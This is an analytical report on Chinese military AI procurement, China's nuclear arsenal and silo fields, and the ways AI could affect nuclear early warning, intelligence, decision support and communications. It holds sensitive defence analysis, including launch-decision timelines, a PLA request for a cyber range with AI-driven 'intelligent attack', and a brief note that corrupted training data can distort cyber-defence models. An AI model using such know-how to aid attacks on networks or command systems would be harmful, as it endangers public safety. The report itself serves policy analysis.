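McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter chip controls in an analysis published in April 2026, shortly before a House committee was due to discuss bills to tighten them. They write that the PLA "is deploying those models" for military purposes. But their evidence consists of requests, and CSET had warned in its own study two months earlier that requests do not show whether a project produced anything the PLA adopted. They acknowledge that many notices require Chinese technology and that they cannot estimate how widely the PLA uses American chips.

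Claims about performance need similar care. Sun mentions researchers at Xi'an Technological University whose DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. The comparison measures speed, not the quality of the assessments.

### A cyber range in Anhui

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province posted a notice for a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". This is a cyber range, a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. The system had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and provide "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

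An analyst would probably classify this as offensive hacking. But people who train to defend a network need someone or something to attack it, so the same words would also fit a defensive course. The notice supports the conclusion that one unit wanted a training system in which a language model would carry out attacks or help with them. Stronger conclusions need other evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | What researchers report for the Anhui range |
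|---|---|---|
| The unit wanted the system (a wish) | Request for proposal | Yes, from March 2025 |
| A company agreed to supply it (a contract) | Award notice | None |
| The unit received it (a delivered system) | Acceptance record, payment or the supplier's account | None |
| The unit uses it (a system in use) | Reports of training, photographs or traces in a real attack | None |

The House committees cite a 10 July notice for a military cyber range that contains the same two phrases about attack and penetration. A second unit may have copied the first one's text, or the Anhui unit may have advertised its project again. A second advertisement would confirm the unit's interest but also suggest that it still lacked the system. IANS notes that the committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

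Analysts can trace a few products from purchase to use. Sichuan Tengden, a private company founded in 2016, sold its TB-001 drone to the Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. The flights show that the drone is in use, which an award notice could not, but they don't show how much AI it carries.

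### The visitors to Zhipu

The most direct allegation of contact between a leading AI developer and a PLA intelligence unit comes from a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, not from purchase notices. The committees wrote in an annex that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include intercepting signals, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

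The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence analysts normally use this phrase when a judgement is plausible but they lack enough good evidence to be more confident. The annex is about a page long at most, and the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have wanted to buy GLM, ask about flaws its developers had found in other people's software, or warn the company about its own security. IANS's account includes no reply from Zhipu.

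Zhipu was already on the US Commerce Department's blacklist, and the October 2024 notice shows that at least one unit wanted its models. The visits are suspicious mainly because of who made them. A hacking unit has an obvious use for GLM-5.3, but it could download the published weights without a visit. Regular meetings would matter more if Zhipu offered something it does not publish, such as an unreleased model, engineers' help or early notice of software flaws. The public part of the report does not show that it did. The committees may know more, because they also received classified briefings.

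### Missing, false and withdrawn notices

CSET's collections contain no classified documents. The PLA also awards some contracts by invitation, and McFaul and colleagues think firms bid for small public contracts partly to gain access to the invitation-only ones. Established defence companies probably do much of the secret work, so the public notices may make private firms look more important than they are. In 2021 the CSET team estimated that China probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on military AI, about three times the two-year total of the later award notices. The estimate is rough and covers an earlier period, but the difference suggests that most of the spending does not appear in the public notices.

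Some of the public material is false. Sun describes 100 Trust, a Taiyuan company with 266 employees and clearance for classified projects, which won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek. The company boasted that Xi Jinping had reviewed its products three times. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Force's procurement department banned it from all military purchasing for a year for submitting falsified materials in a bid. Sun does not say which bid, so it is unclear whether the falsification affected any DeepSeek contract. The case shows that some buyers check what suppliers tell them. Still, an award notice records what a company promised, so analysts who count contracts will also count promises that were not kept.

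Corruption among the buyers makes the problem worse. Sun cites a database from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that lists more than 100 senior officers removed in recent purges, many in connection with corrupt purchasing in the Rocket Force and the PLA's equipment departments. A corrupt officer might order a system because of who sells it, even if no one needs it.

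The PLA could publish a few sensational false requests to mislead foreigners, but thousands would be hard to sustain, because real companies spend time preparing bids and would soon stop if the contracts never materialized. CSET says the PLA publishes its requests openly to reach commercial firms that have never worked with it and can't bid on contracts they haven't heard of. Leaving out sensitive projects would also be a much easier way to deceive foreigners than inventing fake ones.

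Readers cannot easily check the notices. The requests in CSET's 2026 study are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive, although they invite readers to contact them about sources. Other groups have found similar requests, so CSET probably did not misread the general pattern. But all of these studies may have drawn on the same PLA websites, in which case any bias in what the PLA chose to post would affect every one of them. Sun warns that Beijing has already restricted foreign access to company registrations and court records and may do the same with military purchasing. If it does, a fall in the number of notices after 2026 would be weak evidence that the PLA was buying less AI.

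### The Rocket Force and nuclear command

None of the notices in CSET's published studies or in IANS's account of the House investigation is for AI in NC3. The CSET team looked at this question in its study of 2020 contracts and found no sign that China was focusing on automated nuclear launch. The PLA bought software for command and automated targeting less often than any other category, and most of it seemed designed to support human decisions.

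The Rocket Force bought the TB-001, a drone that watches ships near Taiwan, and WireScreen found that the force was among the units that sought Nvidia chips. But the force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles, and the drone is more obviously useful for the conventional ones.

Some requests could affect nuclear weapons indirectly. Sonar software that helps the PLA find American attack submarines might also help it find those that carry nuclear missiles. A system that predicts political crises from the news could shape what Chinese leaders believe about American intentions. Probasco and colleagues worry that Washington would then have to consider how its signals affect the system's predictions as well as how people interpret them. Neither kind of system is part of NC3, and no notice shows that a leader has used one in a crisis.

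The absence of NC3 notices is weak evidence that China has no programme to put AI into NC3, because the PLA would probably keep such contracts secret. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a programme exists, and a 5 per cent chance that it would produce a public notice if it did. Finding no notice should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 49 per cent. If the chance of a notice were 50 per cent, the estimate would fall to 33 per cent. A public request from the Aerospace Force for software to sort missile-warning alerts would be far more informative than finding none, although it would show only that the force had asked for the software.

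## What imagery, satellites and missile tests show about the nuclear force

Purchase notices contain almost nothing about China's nuclear weapons, but silos, missile trucks and submarines are large enough to look for in commercial satellite images. China has never published the size of its arsenal, so outsiders estimate it by counting launchers, working out which missile each one fires and how many warheads that missile carries, and adding up the results.

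### Garages, parades and postal codes

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Federation of American Scientists makes its estimate. The PLA increasingly builds its bases to standard layouts, so an analyst who knows one missile base can recognize another. Garages help analysts count launchers. The 647 Brigade at Zhangye, in Gansu province, has two new garages with 12 bays each, enough for 24 launch trucks. In March 2022, about 24 DF-26 launchers took part in an exercise some 240 kilometres to the south. These launchers may have belonged to the brigade, but the matching numbers don't prove it.

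At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed a missile canister marked "DF-31BJ". The J probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the PLA's word for a silo, which suggests that this is the missile meant for the desert silos. Addresses can also be useful. Lewis (2005) noted in *Rumsfeld to Visit China's 2nd Artillery HQ* that scientists in the missile force usually printed the postal code of its headquarters on their papers.

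Analysts also check leaks against images. In early 2024 the press reported an American intelligence finding that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. That April and May, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos in the field near Yumen. The covers were too low to load a missile under but would have protected an open silo during repairs. Because the images are separate evidence, they support the leak better than a second newspaper story based on it would.

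### How the silo fields came to light

Work on the three silo fields began in March 2020, and the public learned of them in the summer of 2021. Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, of the Middlebury Institute in California, identified the first near Yumen. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen found the second near Hami, in Xinjiang, and Roderick Lee, of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, found the third near Ordos, in Inner Mongolia. Analysts recognized the construction sites by their dome-shaped shelters, which were similar to those the PLA had used at Jilantai, a missile training area they already knew.

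At Yumen and Hami, the silos are about three kilometres apart in an almost perfect triangular grid. The spacing near Ordos is similar, but the pattern is looser. The three fields cover about 2,970 square kilometres in total, or 0.03 per cent of China, so finding them by eye took skill and some luck.

Machine learning can shorten this kind of search. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to recognize Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites and ran it on images of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Searching with the network's shortlist of possible sites took 42 minutes, compared with about 60 hours without it, and was about as accurate.

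People still have to check the results. Suppose a program divides China into 9.6 million squares of one square kilometre, wrongly flags one in 10,000, and finds 90 per cent of 320 silos. It would report 960 false sites and 288 real ones, so fewer than a quarter of its leads would be silos. The silos' grid layout would help an analyst pick them out if the false sites were scattered randomly, roughly 100 kilometres apart, but real errors are not random. Wind turbines, for example, also stand in regular rows, and some Chinese commentators suggested in 2021 that the Yumen site was a wind farm.

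### Where the figure of 620 warheads comes from

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads, of which they assign 601 to forces in service:

| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles on trucks | 300 | 100 |
| DF-31B missiles for the three new silo fields | 320 | 150 |
| DF-5 missiles in older and new silos | 23 | 71 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG missiles on trucks | 104 | 104 |
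| DF-41 missiles on trucks | 28 | 84 |
| JL-3 missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| H-6N bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for launchers not yet in service | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

The 150 warheads for the new silos are the weakest part of the estimate. Kristensen and colleagues could match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 from the forces they could observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to those silos. They assume that China has already made about half of the warheads the silo fields will need. Without the silo warheads and the 19 for future launchers, the total would be about 450. The estimate of 620 therefore depends partly on an official claim that the public can't check.

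SIPRI's total is also 620. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that SIPRI thinks China may be deploying more of its warheads. But Kristensen and Korda, who wrote the federation's estimates, also wrote SIPRI's chapter on world nuclear forces in 2024, so the matching totals are not independent confirmation.

Kristensen and colleagues think China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, many of them in a central depot in the Qinling mountains. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 were mounted on missiles in January 2026. Satellite images can show a silo's lid, but not whether the missile underneath has a warhead.

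### 320 silos or 350

The three fields contain 320 silos, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 near Ordos. China is also building 30 silos in the mountains of central and eastern China for the DF-5, an older and larger liquid-fuelled missile. Writers who include these count 350. Both figures cover only new silos. Adding the 18 older DF-5 silos to the 350 gives 368, and adding the roughly 15 training silos at Jilantai as well gives about 383.

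Some silos may not be meant for nuclear weapons. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA describes a study by Eli Tirk, of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, of a new type of launcher at Jilantai. Tirk estimated from images that its shafts are between 6.4 and 11.8 metres deep, too shallow for an intercontinental missile. They could hold the Rocket Force's shorter-range missiles, nearly all of which are conventional.

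Even a correct silo count does not give the number of missiles. The Pentagon estimates that China has 550 intercontinental launchers but only 400 missiles. Kristensen and colleagues could not confirm the Pentagon's claim that more than 100 silos are loaded, but they accept that commercial satellites may have missed the loading. After years of near silence, Beijing has begun to say more. In September 2026 the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list reported that China had acknowledged for the first time what it keeps in the desert silos (*FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima*, 2026).

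### Evidence for early warning counterstrike

The Pentagon links the loaded silos to early warning counterstrike, which means firing back before an incoming attack lands. It says the satellites "reportedly" have a detection time of 90 seconds and an alert time of three to four minutes, but gives no source. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) lists these times among the details that the Pentagon had not published before.

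The satellites are easier to verify, because other countries can track their orbits. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) lists three satellites that analysts believe provide early warning. The paper was written for the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The Pentagon adds two satellites launched in 2024 and early 2025. China describes the three on Cheng's list as communications satellites, but has published little about them. Cheng also names places with large warning radars, from Korla in the far west to Heilongjiang in the north-east. Satellite photographs can show where these radars are and which way they face, but not how well they work.

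The December 2024 salvo is good evidence that crews can launch quickly from silos. But crews on a planned exercise know roughly when the order will come, and the Pentagon does not say that a simulated satellite alert started the sequence. In a November 2021 exercise that came closer to a real warning, controllers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. The Chinese account did not specify whether the missiles were nuclear.

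Kristensen and colleagues caution that none of this proves a formal change of policy. China could want fast missiles and early warning so it can disperse its forces in a crisis, and may still intend to wait for an attack to land before retaliating. If only about 34 warheads are mounted, the PLA would also have to arm most of the missiles in its silos during a crisis before it could use them in an early warning counterstrike. Tunnels at two of the silo fields might hold warheads for this purpose, but no one outside China has confirmed what is in them.

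### How many minutes are left

The leader gets only part of the roughly 26 minutes that remain after a satellite alert. China's real times are secret, so the calculation below assumes six minutes for officers to assess the warning and reach the leadership, four to send and check an order, and two for a missile to launch and clear its silo.

| Minutes | Satellite warning only | Leader waits for radar | Attack from a nearby submarine |
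|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Time before the warning arrives | 4 | 20.5 | 4 |
| Assess it and reach the leadership | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Send and check the order | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Launch and get clear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Left for the decision | 14 | 2.5 | none |

In the middle column, a radar first detects the warhead 4,000 kilometres away, and the officers have already reached the leader by then. The result is close to Kristensen's estimate, quoted by Cheng, that such a posture would allow only "a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact". But if sending the order took seven minutes instead of four, waiting for the radar would leave no time to deliberate.

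If a submarine attacked from close to the coast, the leader would have to skip some of the checks or accept that the first warheads would land before China could respond. Missiles on trucks hidden in mountain tunnels do not have to be launched before the warheads land. Kristensen and colleagues argue that even a large nuclear power could not destroy all of these trucks, so China could retaliate without keeping its missiles on alert in peacetime.

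### Missile tests in the Pacific

China usually tests long-range missiles inside its own borders, on unusually steep or shortened flights. In September 2024 the Rocket Force fired an unarmed DF-31B from Hainan island about 11,000 kilometres into the ocean near French Polynesia, China's first such test since 1980. The Pentagon thinks the PLA was checking the missile's full range and rehearsing a launch meant to intimidate an enemy during a war. China warned the United States and France in advance, but not Japan or the Philippines.

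Xinhua announced in *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) that a navy nuclear submarine had fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific at midday on 6 July 2026, and that the missile had landed in the intended area. *China test launches strategic SLBM* (Hill, 2026) places the test in the South Pacific and reports that several countries in the region condemned it.

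Xinhua did not name the missile. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2, which flew more than 7,200 kilometres in its first test to maximum range. In *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*, Guo and Liang (2026) quote Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military expert, who thought it was the type shown at the 2025 parade, with a range of over 8,000 kilometres. The distance doesn't show which missile it was, because a longer-range missile can also fly 7,200 kilometres. China would have lost little by firing an old JL-2, since Kristensen and colleagues think the newer JL-3 has replaced it on all six submarines.

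The identification matters because the two missiles have different ranges. A JL-2 fired from waters near China could hit Alaska or Hawaii but not the mainland United States. A JL-3 could reach the north-western states, but only from northern Chinese waters, not from the South China Sea, where the submarines have their main base.

Outsiders also disagree about how unusual the launch was. The South China Morning Post's *Nuclear-powered Chinese submarine fires test missile in the Pacific* (2026) called it the PLA's first known test of a submarine-based missile since 1982, but Kristensen and colleagues list a JL-3 test in 2018 and at least two more since. The newspaper's description would be more accurate if limited to tests that China announced.

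The test is good evidence that a Chinese submarine can fire a long-range missile. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing could reach a submerged crew during a war, because the launch was planned for noon in peacetime. It also doesn't show whether submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol. American officials have suggested only in private that they do.

### Bunkers, tunnels and cables

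Public information about China's command bunkers is dated and limited. Lewis quotes a heavily censored American intelligence report that placed the missile force's routine command centre in the basement of its headquarters at Qinghe, a Beijing suburb. In an emergency, its commanders would have joined the PLA's General Staff elsewhere. In 2005, Lewis wrote that the national command complex was in the Western Hills outside the city. The PLA has since reorganized the missile force and the General Staff, so the buildings may still be in use under different arrangements.

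Newer sites are easier to follow because analysts can watch the digging. At Yumen, workers have been tunnelling since early 2025 into a mountain beside what Kristensen and colleagues take to be the field's headquarters. Hami has two underground complexes, finished in 2022 and 2023, but nobody has found one near Ordos. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026) report in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* that satellite images also show a wide network of other military sites around the silos. A tunnel could hold warheads, a command post or both, and its entrance might look much the same from above in each case.

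The Pentagon reports that the PLA has its own vast fibre-optic network across mainland China. Kristensen and colleagues have seen communications or surveillance towers at all three silo fields. If orders could travel by several routes, an attacker would find it harder to cut the missiles off. Commercial images may show a trench or a tower, but not which cable carries nuclear orders or whether conventional units share it.

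China publishes a general outline of how its forces would go on alert. In a report to a nuclear treaty conference in April 2026, it wrote that its forces normally keep a "moderate" level of alert and raise it only when the Central Military Commission orders them to. Foreign analysts have reconstructed six stages, from everyday readiness to a formal launch order. At the fourth stage, designated base commanders may launch once the formal order arrives. A counterstrike launched on early warning would leave only minutes for the last stages, so the earlier ones would have to be complete before the attack.

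### The record of warhead forecasts

American agencies have been forecasting the size of China's arsenal for more than 40 years. Kristensen and colleagues review their predictions, several of which have been badly wrong:

| Forecast | Number expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1984 | more than 800 by 1994 | low 200s as late as 2020 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1999 | more than 460 by 2020 | low 200s |
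| Pentagon, 2020 | about double the low 200s by 2030 | more than 400 by 2022 |
| Pentagon, 2021 | up to 700 by 2027 | about 620 in 2026 |
| Pentagon, 2022 | about 1,500 by 2035 | too early to tell |

The early forecasts were much too high, and the 2020 forecast was much too low. The later estimates are also uncertain. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) starts from about 290 warheads in 2019, so it describes an arsenal that has more than doubled, while by the Pentagon's figures it has nearly tripled.

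The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 but has stopped repeating its forecast for 2035. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, about 100 warheads a year. The Pentagon wrote that production slowed in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate rose by only about 20 between early 2025 and 2026, a pace that would bring the total to about 700 by 2030. If China put a missile with one warhead in every new silo, the total would be just under 800. To reach 1,000, it would also need more submarines, more DF-26 warheads or several warheads on some of the silo missiles.

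### Is the Pentagon's figure too low?

Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (2026) that the Pentagon understates China's nuclear force. He finds it absurd that China would slow warhead production while building so many launchers, and he points to satellite images of expanding factories for warhead parts. He also thinks "more than 100" loaded silos means closer to 150.

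The Pentagon's numbers are consistent with that. If 320 of the 550 launchers are new silos and the other 230 have one missile each, 170 missiles are left for the silos. But a loaded missile need not have a warhead, and China may have made warheads in advance for missiles it is only now putting into service. Warhead production could then slow for a year or two while the force in the field kept growing. The factories are better evidence for Schneider's view, although their size is a clearer sign of what China could produce in future than of what it produces now.

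Schneider goes further, suggesting that Chinese disinformation or "deep state" analysis explains the Pentagon's figure, but he offers no direct evidence of either. He also cites the analyst Richard Fisher's forecast of 6,328 to 8,260 warheads by 2035, which would require far more plutonium than China is estimated to have. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, put China's military stock at about 2.9 tonnes in 2023. If each warhead uses three kilograms, that is enough for about 970. Two new reactors might eventually supply 330 kilograms a year, enough for another 990 warheads over nine years. Fisher's lower figure would take 19 tonnes. Designs that rely more on highly enriched uranium would need less plutonium, and Zhang considers fissile material a weaker constraint than many analysts assume, but the gap is very large.

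Cheng focuses more on what the weapons are for. She accepts that the arsenal is growing and that China is probably adopting early warning counterstrike, but argues that the worst interpretation is not the most likely one. She listed the changes she would expect if China were abandoning its no-first-use pledge. She found more mounted warheads and more drills at high alert, but no exercises in which China fired first and no official retreat from the pledge. A country that feared a first strike would also mount more warheads, so the changes she found are weak evidence that China is abandoning the pledge. The absence of first-use exercises would be stronger evidence that China is keeping it if outsiders could be confident of detecting such exercises.

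Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, reaches a similar conclusion about motive. He argues that China built its older force mainly against the Soviet Union and had to change it once Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011. He expects future growth to depend heavily on American missile defences and weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles before launch.

Some American officials expect China to match the United States within about five years. According to Kristensen and colleagues, even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile. To reach 3,000 in five years, China would have to add nearly 480 a year, almost five times its fastest recent rate. The officials may be counting only mounted warheads, a much smaller number to match, but China's practice of storing its warheads would then matter even more. The evidence favours a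 force of roughly 600 warheads that could grow much larger, built mainly to survive an attack. It does not rule out that Chinese leaders would also use such a force to threaten others over Taiwan.

### Software in the warning system

Images cannot show whether AI helps sort the alarms, because any new computers would fit inside the existing buildings. Analysts saw covers go up over the repairs when the silo lids failed, but a fault in the warning software would not be visible in images.

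The reported alert time does not show that China's system uses AI either. Decades before modern machine learning, trained American crews could report missile launches within minutes using infrared satellites and simpler signal processing. China's system could work the same way.

The timing shows why the PLA might want such software. In the example where the leader waits for radar, saving three minutes on sending and checking the order would give the leader 5.5 minutes to decide instead of 2.5, though ordinary automation might save the same three minutes.

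## How AI can affect nuclear command, communications and survivability

China could use AI in the system that warns its leaders and carries their orders to its nuclear forces. An enemy could also use AI to find China's launchers and submarines or to break into its networks. Saalman tried to list the nuclear and related systems in China, India and the United States in which AI may already play a part.

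Her Chinese examples vary a lot in quality. In her executive summary, she lists the DF-26 missile and hypersonic gliders (warheads that manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere) among the systems into which China "has integrated" such functions. In the body of the paper, she writes only that AI pattern recognition "would" help the DF-26 hit moving ships, which suggests AI would be useful but doesn't show that the missile has it.

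The table grades the evidence for Saalman's main examples. "Documented" means a contract or the developer's own publication supports the example, "reported" means a news story does, and "inferred" means she reasons from the system's purpose.

| Function | Chinese example | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A state missile maker has worked since 2015 on deep learning to recognize targets and combine radar data | Chinese newspaper, 2018 | Reported |
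| Early warning | An air force academy developed AI to predict the paths of hypersonic gliders | Hong Kong newspaper, 2022 | Reported |
| Intelligence | Military units and CASC institutes ordered image-analysis systems for satellites | Contracts, 2020 | Documented purchase |
| Intelligence | An AI-equipped satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier in May 2022 | Article from April 2022 | Unsupported |
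| Decision support | The ground force gave a contract to 4Paradigm, which sells decision-making software | Contract, 2020 | Documented purchase |
| Decision support | H-6N and H-20 bombers may carry automated decision aids | The bombers' missions | Inferred |
| Communications | AI would help the Rocket Force pass on information faster | The force's needs | Inferred |
| Cyber defence | The Strategic Support Force bought a system to detect network threats | Contract, 2020 | Documented purchase |
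| Missile guidance | AI would improve the DF-26 and hypersonic gliders | The weapons' missions | Inferred |
| Maintenance | China's warhead designers study materials and debris with AI | Their own publications | Documented research |

The contracts come from CSET's study of purchases in 2020. None of the buyers in the table is the Rocket Force.

### Early warning

A warning satellite's infrared sensor detects many bright spots that are not missiles, such as fires and sunlight on clouds. AI software could compare each spot with recorded examples, estimate its path and rank the spots for an officer by how likely they are to be missiles. The officer would have fewer false alarms to check and perhaps more time to assess a real launch.

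*On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays 2026), notes that American satellites were already recognizing missile exhaust automatically in the 1970s. Engineers wrote the rules that the detection software followed and could check them. A machine-learning model instead learns patterns from examples, and its engineers may be unable to explain why it raised an alarm.

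Developers also have no recordings of a large nuclear attack, so they have to rely on missile tests, space launches and simulations. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of data from past nuclear crises as a common concern. Running the software in peacetime lets developers count its false alarms, but not measure how often it would miss an attack, because there are no attacks to detect.

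Even measuring a system's false-alarm rate takes a long time. If the system makes n independent checks without a false alarm, the true rate can be put below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million checks without a false alarm.

The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that picks out missile tracks among clutter. But Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Chinese examples are of research on radar data and gliders, but Saalman cites no evidence that China's warning centres use the results.

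### How combining sensors can weaken a safeguard

Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, works because different sensors tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so in the same check is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If the errors are linked, the second number in this calculation has to be the chance that the radar repeats a false alarm the satellite has raised. The joint rate then rises quickly:

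| Share of the satellite's false alarms that the radar repeats | Joint false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 2,000 |

If a satellite and a radar each checked for an attack once an hour and their errors were independent, both would falsely report an attack at the same time about once in 114 years. If the radar repeated half of the satellite's false alarms, this would happen about every 12 weeks.

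AI can create such a link when it combines both sensors' readings into one assessment. A single model may process both streams and misread both because of the same flaw in its training. A satellite alert may also make the radar software more likely to treat a faint echo from that part of the sky as a missile. This helps detect real missiles but raises the risk of a false alarm.

A combined score can also hide disagreement between sensors. Suppose the software raises an alarm when the average confidence of the two sensors exceeds 70 per cent. If the satellite's figure is 99 and the radar's is 45, the average is 72 and the alarm sounds. It would not sound if each sensor had to exceed 70. An officer who sees only the average cannot tell that the radar's figure was as low as 45.

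The danger is greater for China because its radars might not detect a warhead until about ten minutes before impact, so the combined assessment would depend on satellites alone for most of the flight. Hays warns that automated processing may bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first indication. Outsiders don't know whether China combines its warning data in this way.

There is still a good case for fusion. If each sensor independently detects 95 per cent of real attacks, a rule that requires both will catch only about 90 per cent, which leaders who fear a surprise attack may find unacceptable. A safer design would use separately trained programs, show officers both results and treat the combined estimate as extra advice. Even this would not prevent every shared error. For example, both sensors would correctly detect a rocket carrying a civilian satellite, because it is hot and reflects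 radar, but people would still have to work out what it was.

### Intelligence

AI can search far more images and messages than human analysts can, looking for signs such as missile trucks leaving their garages. The Pentagon began using it for this in 2017 with Project Maven, which detects objects in surveillance data. Maven serves conventional operations, but its results could influence a nuclear decision.

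The Chinese evidence for image analysis is fairly good, except for two of the most striking claims. Saalman writes that an AI-powered satellite tracked the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in May 2022, and that details emerged in May 2024 of a Chinese radar satellite photographing the American naval base at Norfolk. Her only source for both is an article published in April 2022, before either date, so it can't support the claims as written, though they may be true.

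She also reports that China equipped its Jilin-1 commercial satellite with AI that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. In machine learning, this would normally mean that 95 of every 100 objects the software flagged were correctly identified. It would not measure how many objects the software missed, which matters more in a search for hidden launchers.

An error in image analysis can spread to other AI systems. If software mistakes fuel lorries at an American base for missile carriers, a language model might include a "missile deployment" in its daily summary, and a forecasting program that uses the summary might raise its estimate of the risk of war. A leader would see three warnings that all depend on one mistake. Shanahan worries about such cascades, and about enemies who might start one deliberately with fake recordings of political or military leaders. He wants American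 officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

### Decision support

Decision-support software would set out a leader's options and estimate how an enemy might respond to each. Hays compares it to a wargame running in almost real time. The software might show an option that tired advisers had missed, such as waiting for data from another sensor or using a hotline.

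The software could also mislead a leader who still makes the formal decision. If a program chooses which reports appear at the top of the screen, it influences what the leader considers. Hays rates this sorting as a medium risk. He rates AI advice that people treat as authoritative under time pressure as a high risk, alongside automated launch. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, could lead people to treat the program's sorting as authoritative advice, which would turn a medium risk into a high one.

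US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, has told Congress that it will use AI to speed up human decisions. In China, a PLA supplier called DataExa advertises an AI wargame named AlphaWar, and Strategic Support Force researchers have tested an experimental military AI with commercial language models from Baidu and iFlytek. This is evidence that the PLA is interested in AI for planning and training, but not that anyone advising Chinese leaders on nuclear weapons uses AI.

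### Communications and cyber defence

Nuclear orders have to get through even if an enemy jams radios, cuts cables and destroys command posts. AI could notice a failing link and reroute messages faster than a human operator could. But the new route might leave out someone who is supposed to see the message. Hays rates this as a medium risk, because changing the route can in effect change who has authority. For example, if a system bypassed a damaged headquarters whose officers normally check that an order is genuine, the order would arrive sooner but without that check.

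Evidence of AI use in nuclear communications is limited for both the United States and China. The US Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists several communications systems in which AI might be used, including very low frequency receivers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software agents to defend military networks, though not specifically nuclear ones. For China, Saalman offers only the inference that faster sorting and sharing of information would help the Rocket Force.

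Cyber defence software learns what normal traffic looks like and flags or blocks anything unusual. This is useful against an intruder who has stolen a valid password. However, a real nuclear alert would also look unusual, with rare messages passing between people who seldom use the system. If the software isolated a command post because of this traffic, it would cut communications that an enemy would want to cut. Su and colleagues also warn that an attacker who corrupts the training data can distort the software's later results.

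The Strategic Support Force's contract with the cybersecurity company EverSec is reasonable evidence that the PLA wanted AI for network defence in 2020. The force no longer exists, and the public record does not show which networks the system was meant to protect.

### Missile guidance and maintenance

AI could help a missile recognize its target in the last seconds of flight or help a glider avoid interceptors. The benefit would be greatest for a conventional DF-26 aimed at a moving ship. A nuclear warhead aimed at a city needs little help, because the city does not move and the warhead does not have to land very precisely. A model trained on too few images might choose the wrong ship, or fail if the enemy changed the target's appearance.

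American missiles show that sophisticated guidance doesn't require AI. The Minuteman III steers by inertial navigation, which tracks position by measuring the missile's own movement, and the submarine-launched Trident II also takes a bearing from the stars. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident and notes that the Minuteman does not learn or adapt as an AI system would. China's JL-2 and JL-3 submarine-launched missiles do not appear in the Chinese discussions of AI that she reviewed.

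Maintenance software looks for signs that a part will soon fail, so engineers can replace it in time. It may miss a defect or recommend needless work, but engineers usually have days or weeks to check its advice. Hays classes this use as low-risk. It is also the use with the strongest American evidence. The US agency responsible for warheads has published a strategy for using AI in their design, production and upkeep. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models. Drones collect images of B-52 bombers' surfaces for inspection.

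China's warhead designers at the Academy of Engineering Physics have published AI research on new materials and on simulating the debris from very fast collisions. Both could be useful for weapons, but they also have civilian uses. Chinese companies write far more openly about AI for maintaining nuclear power stations.

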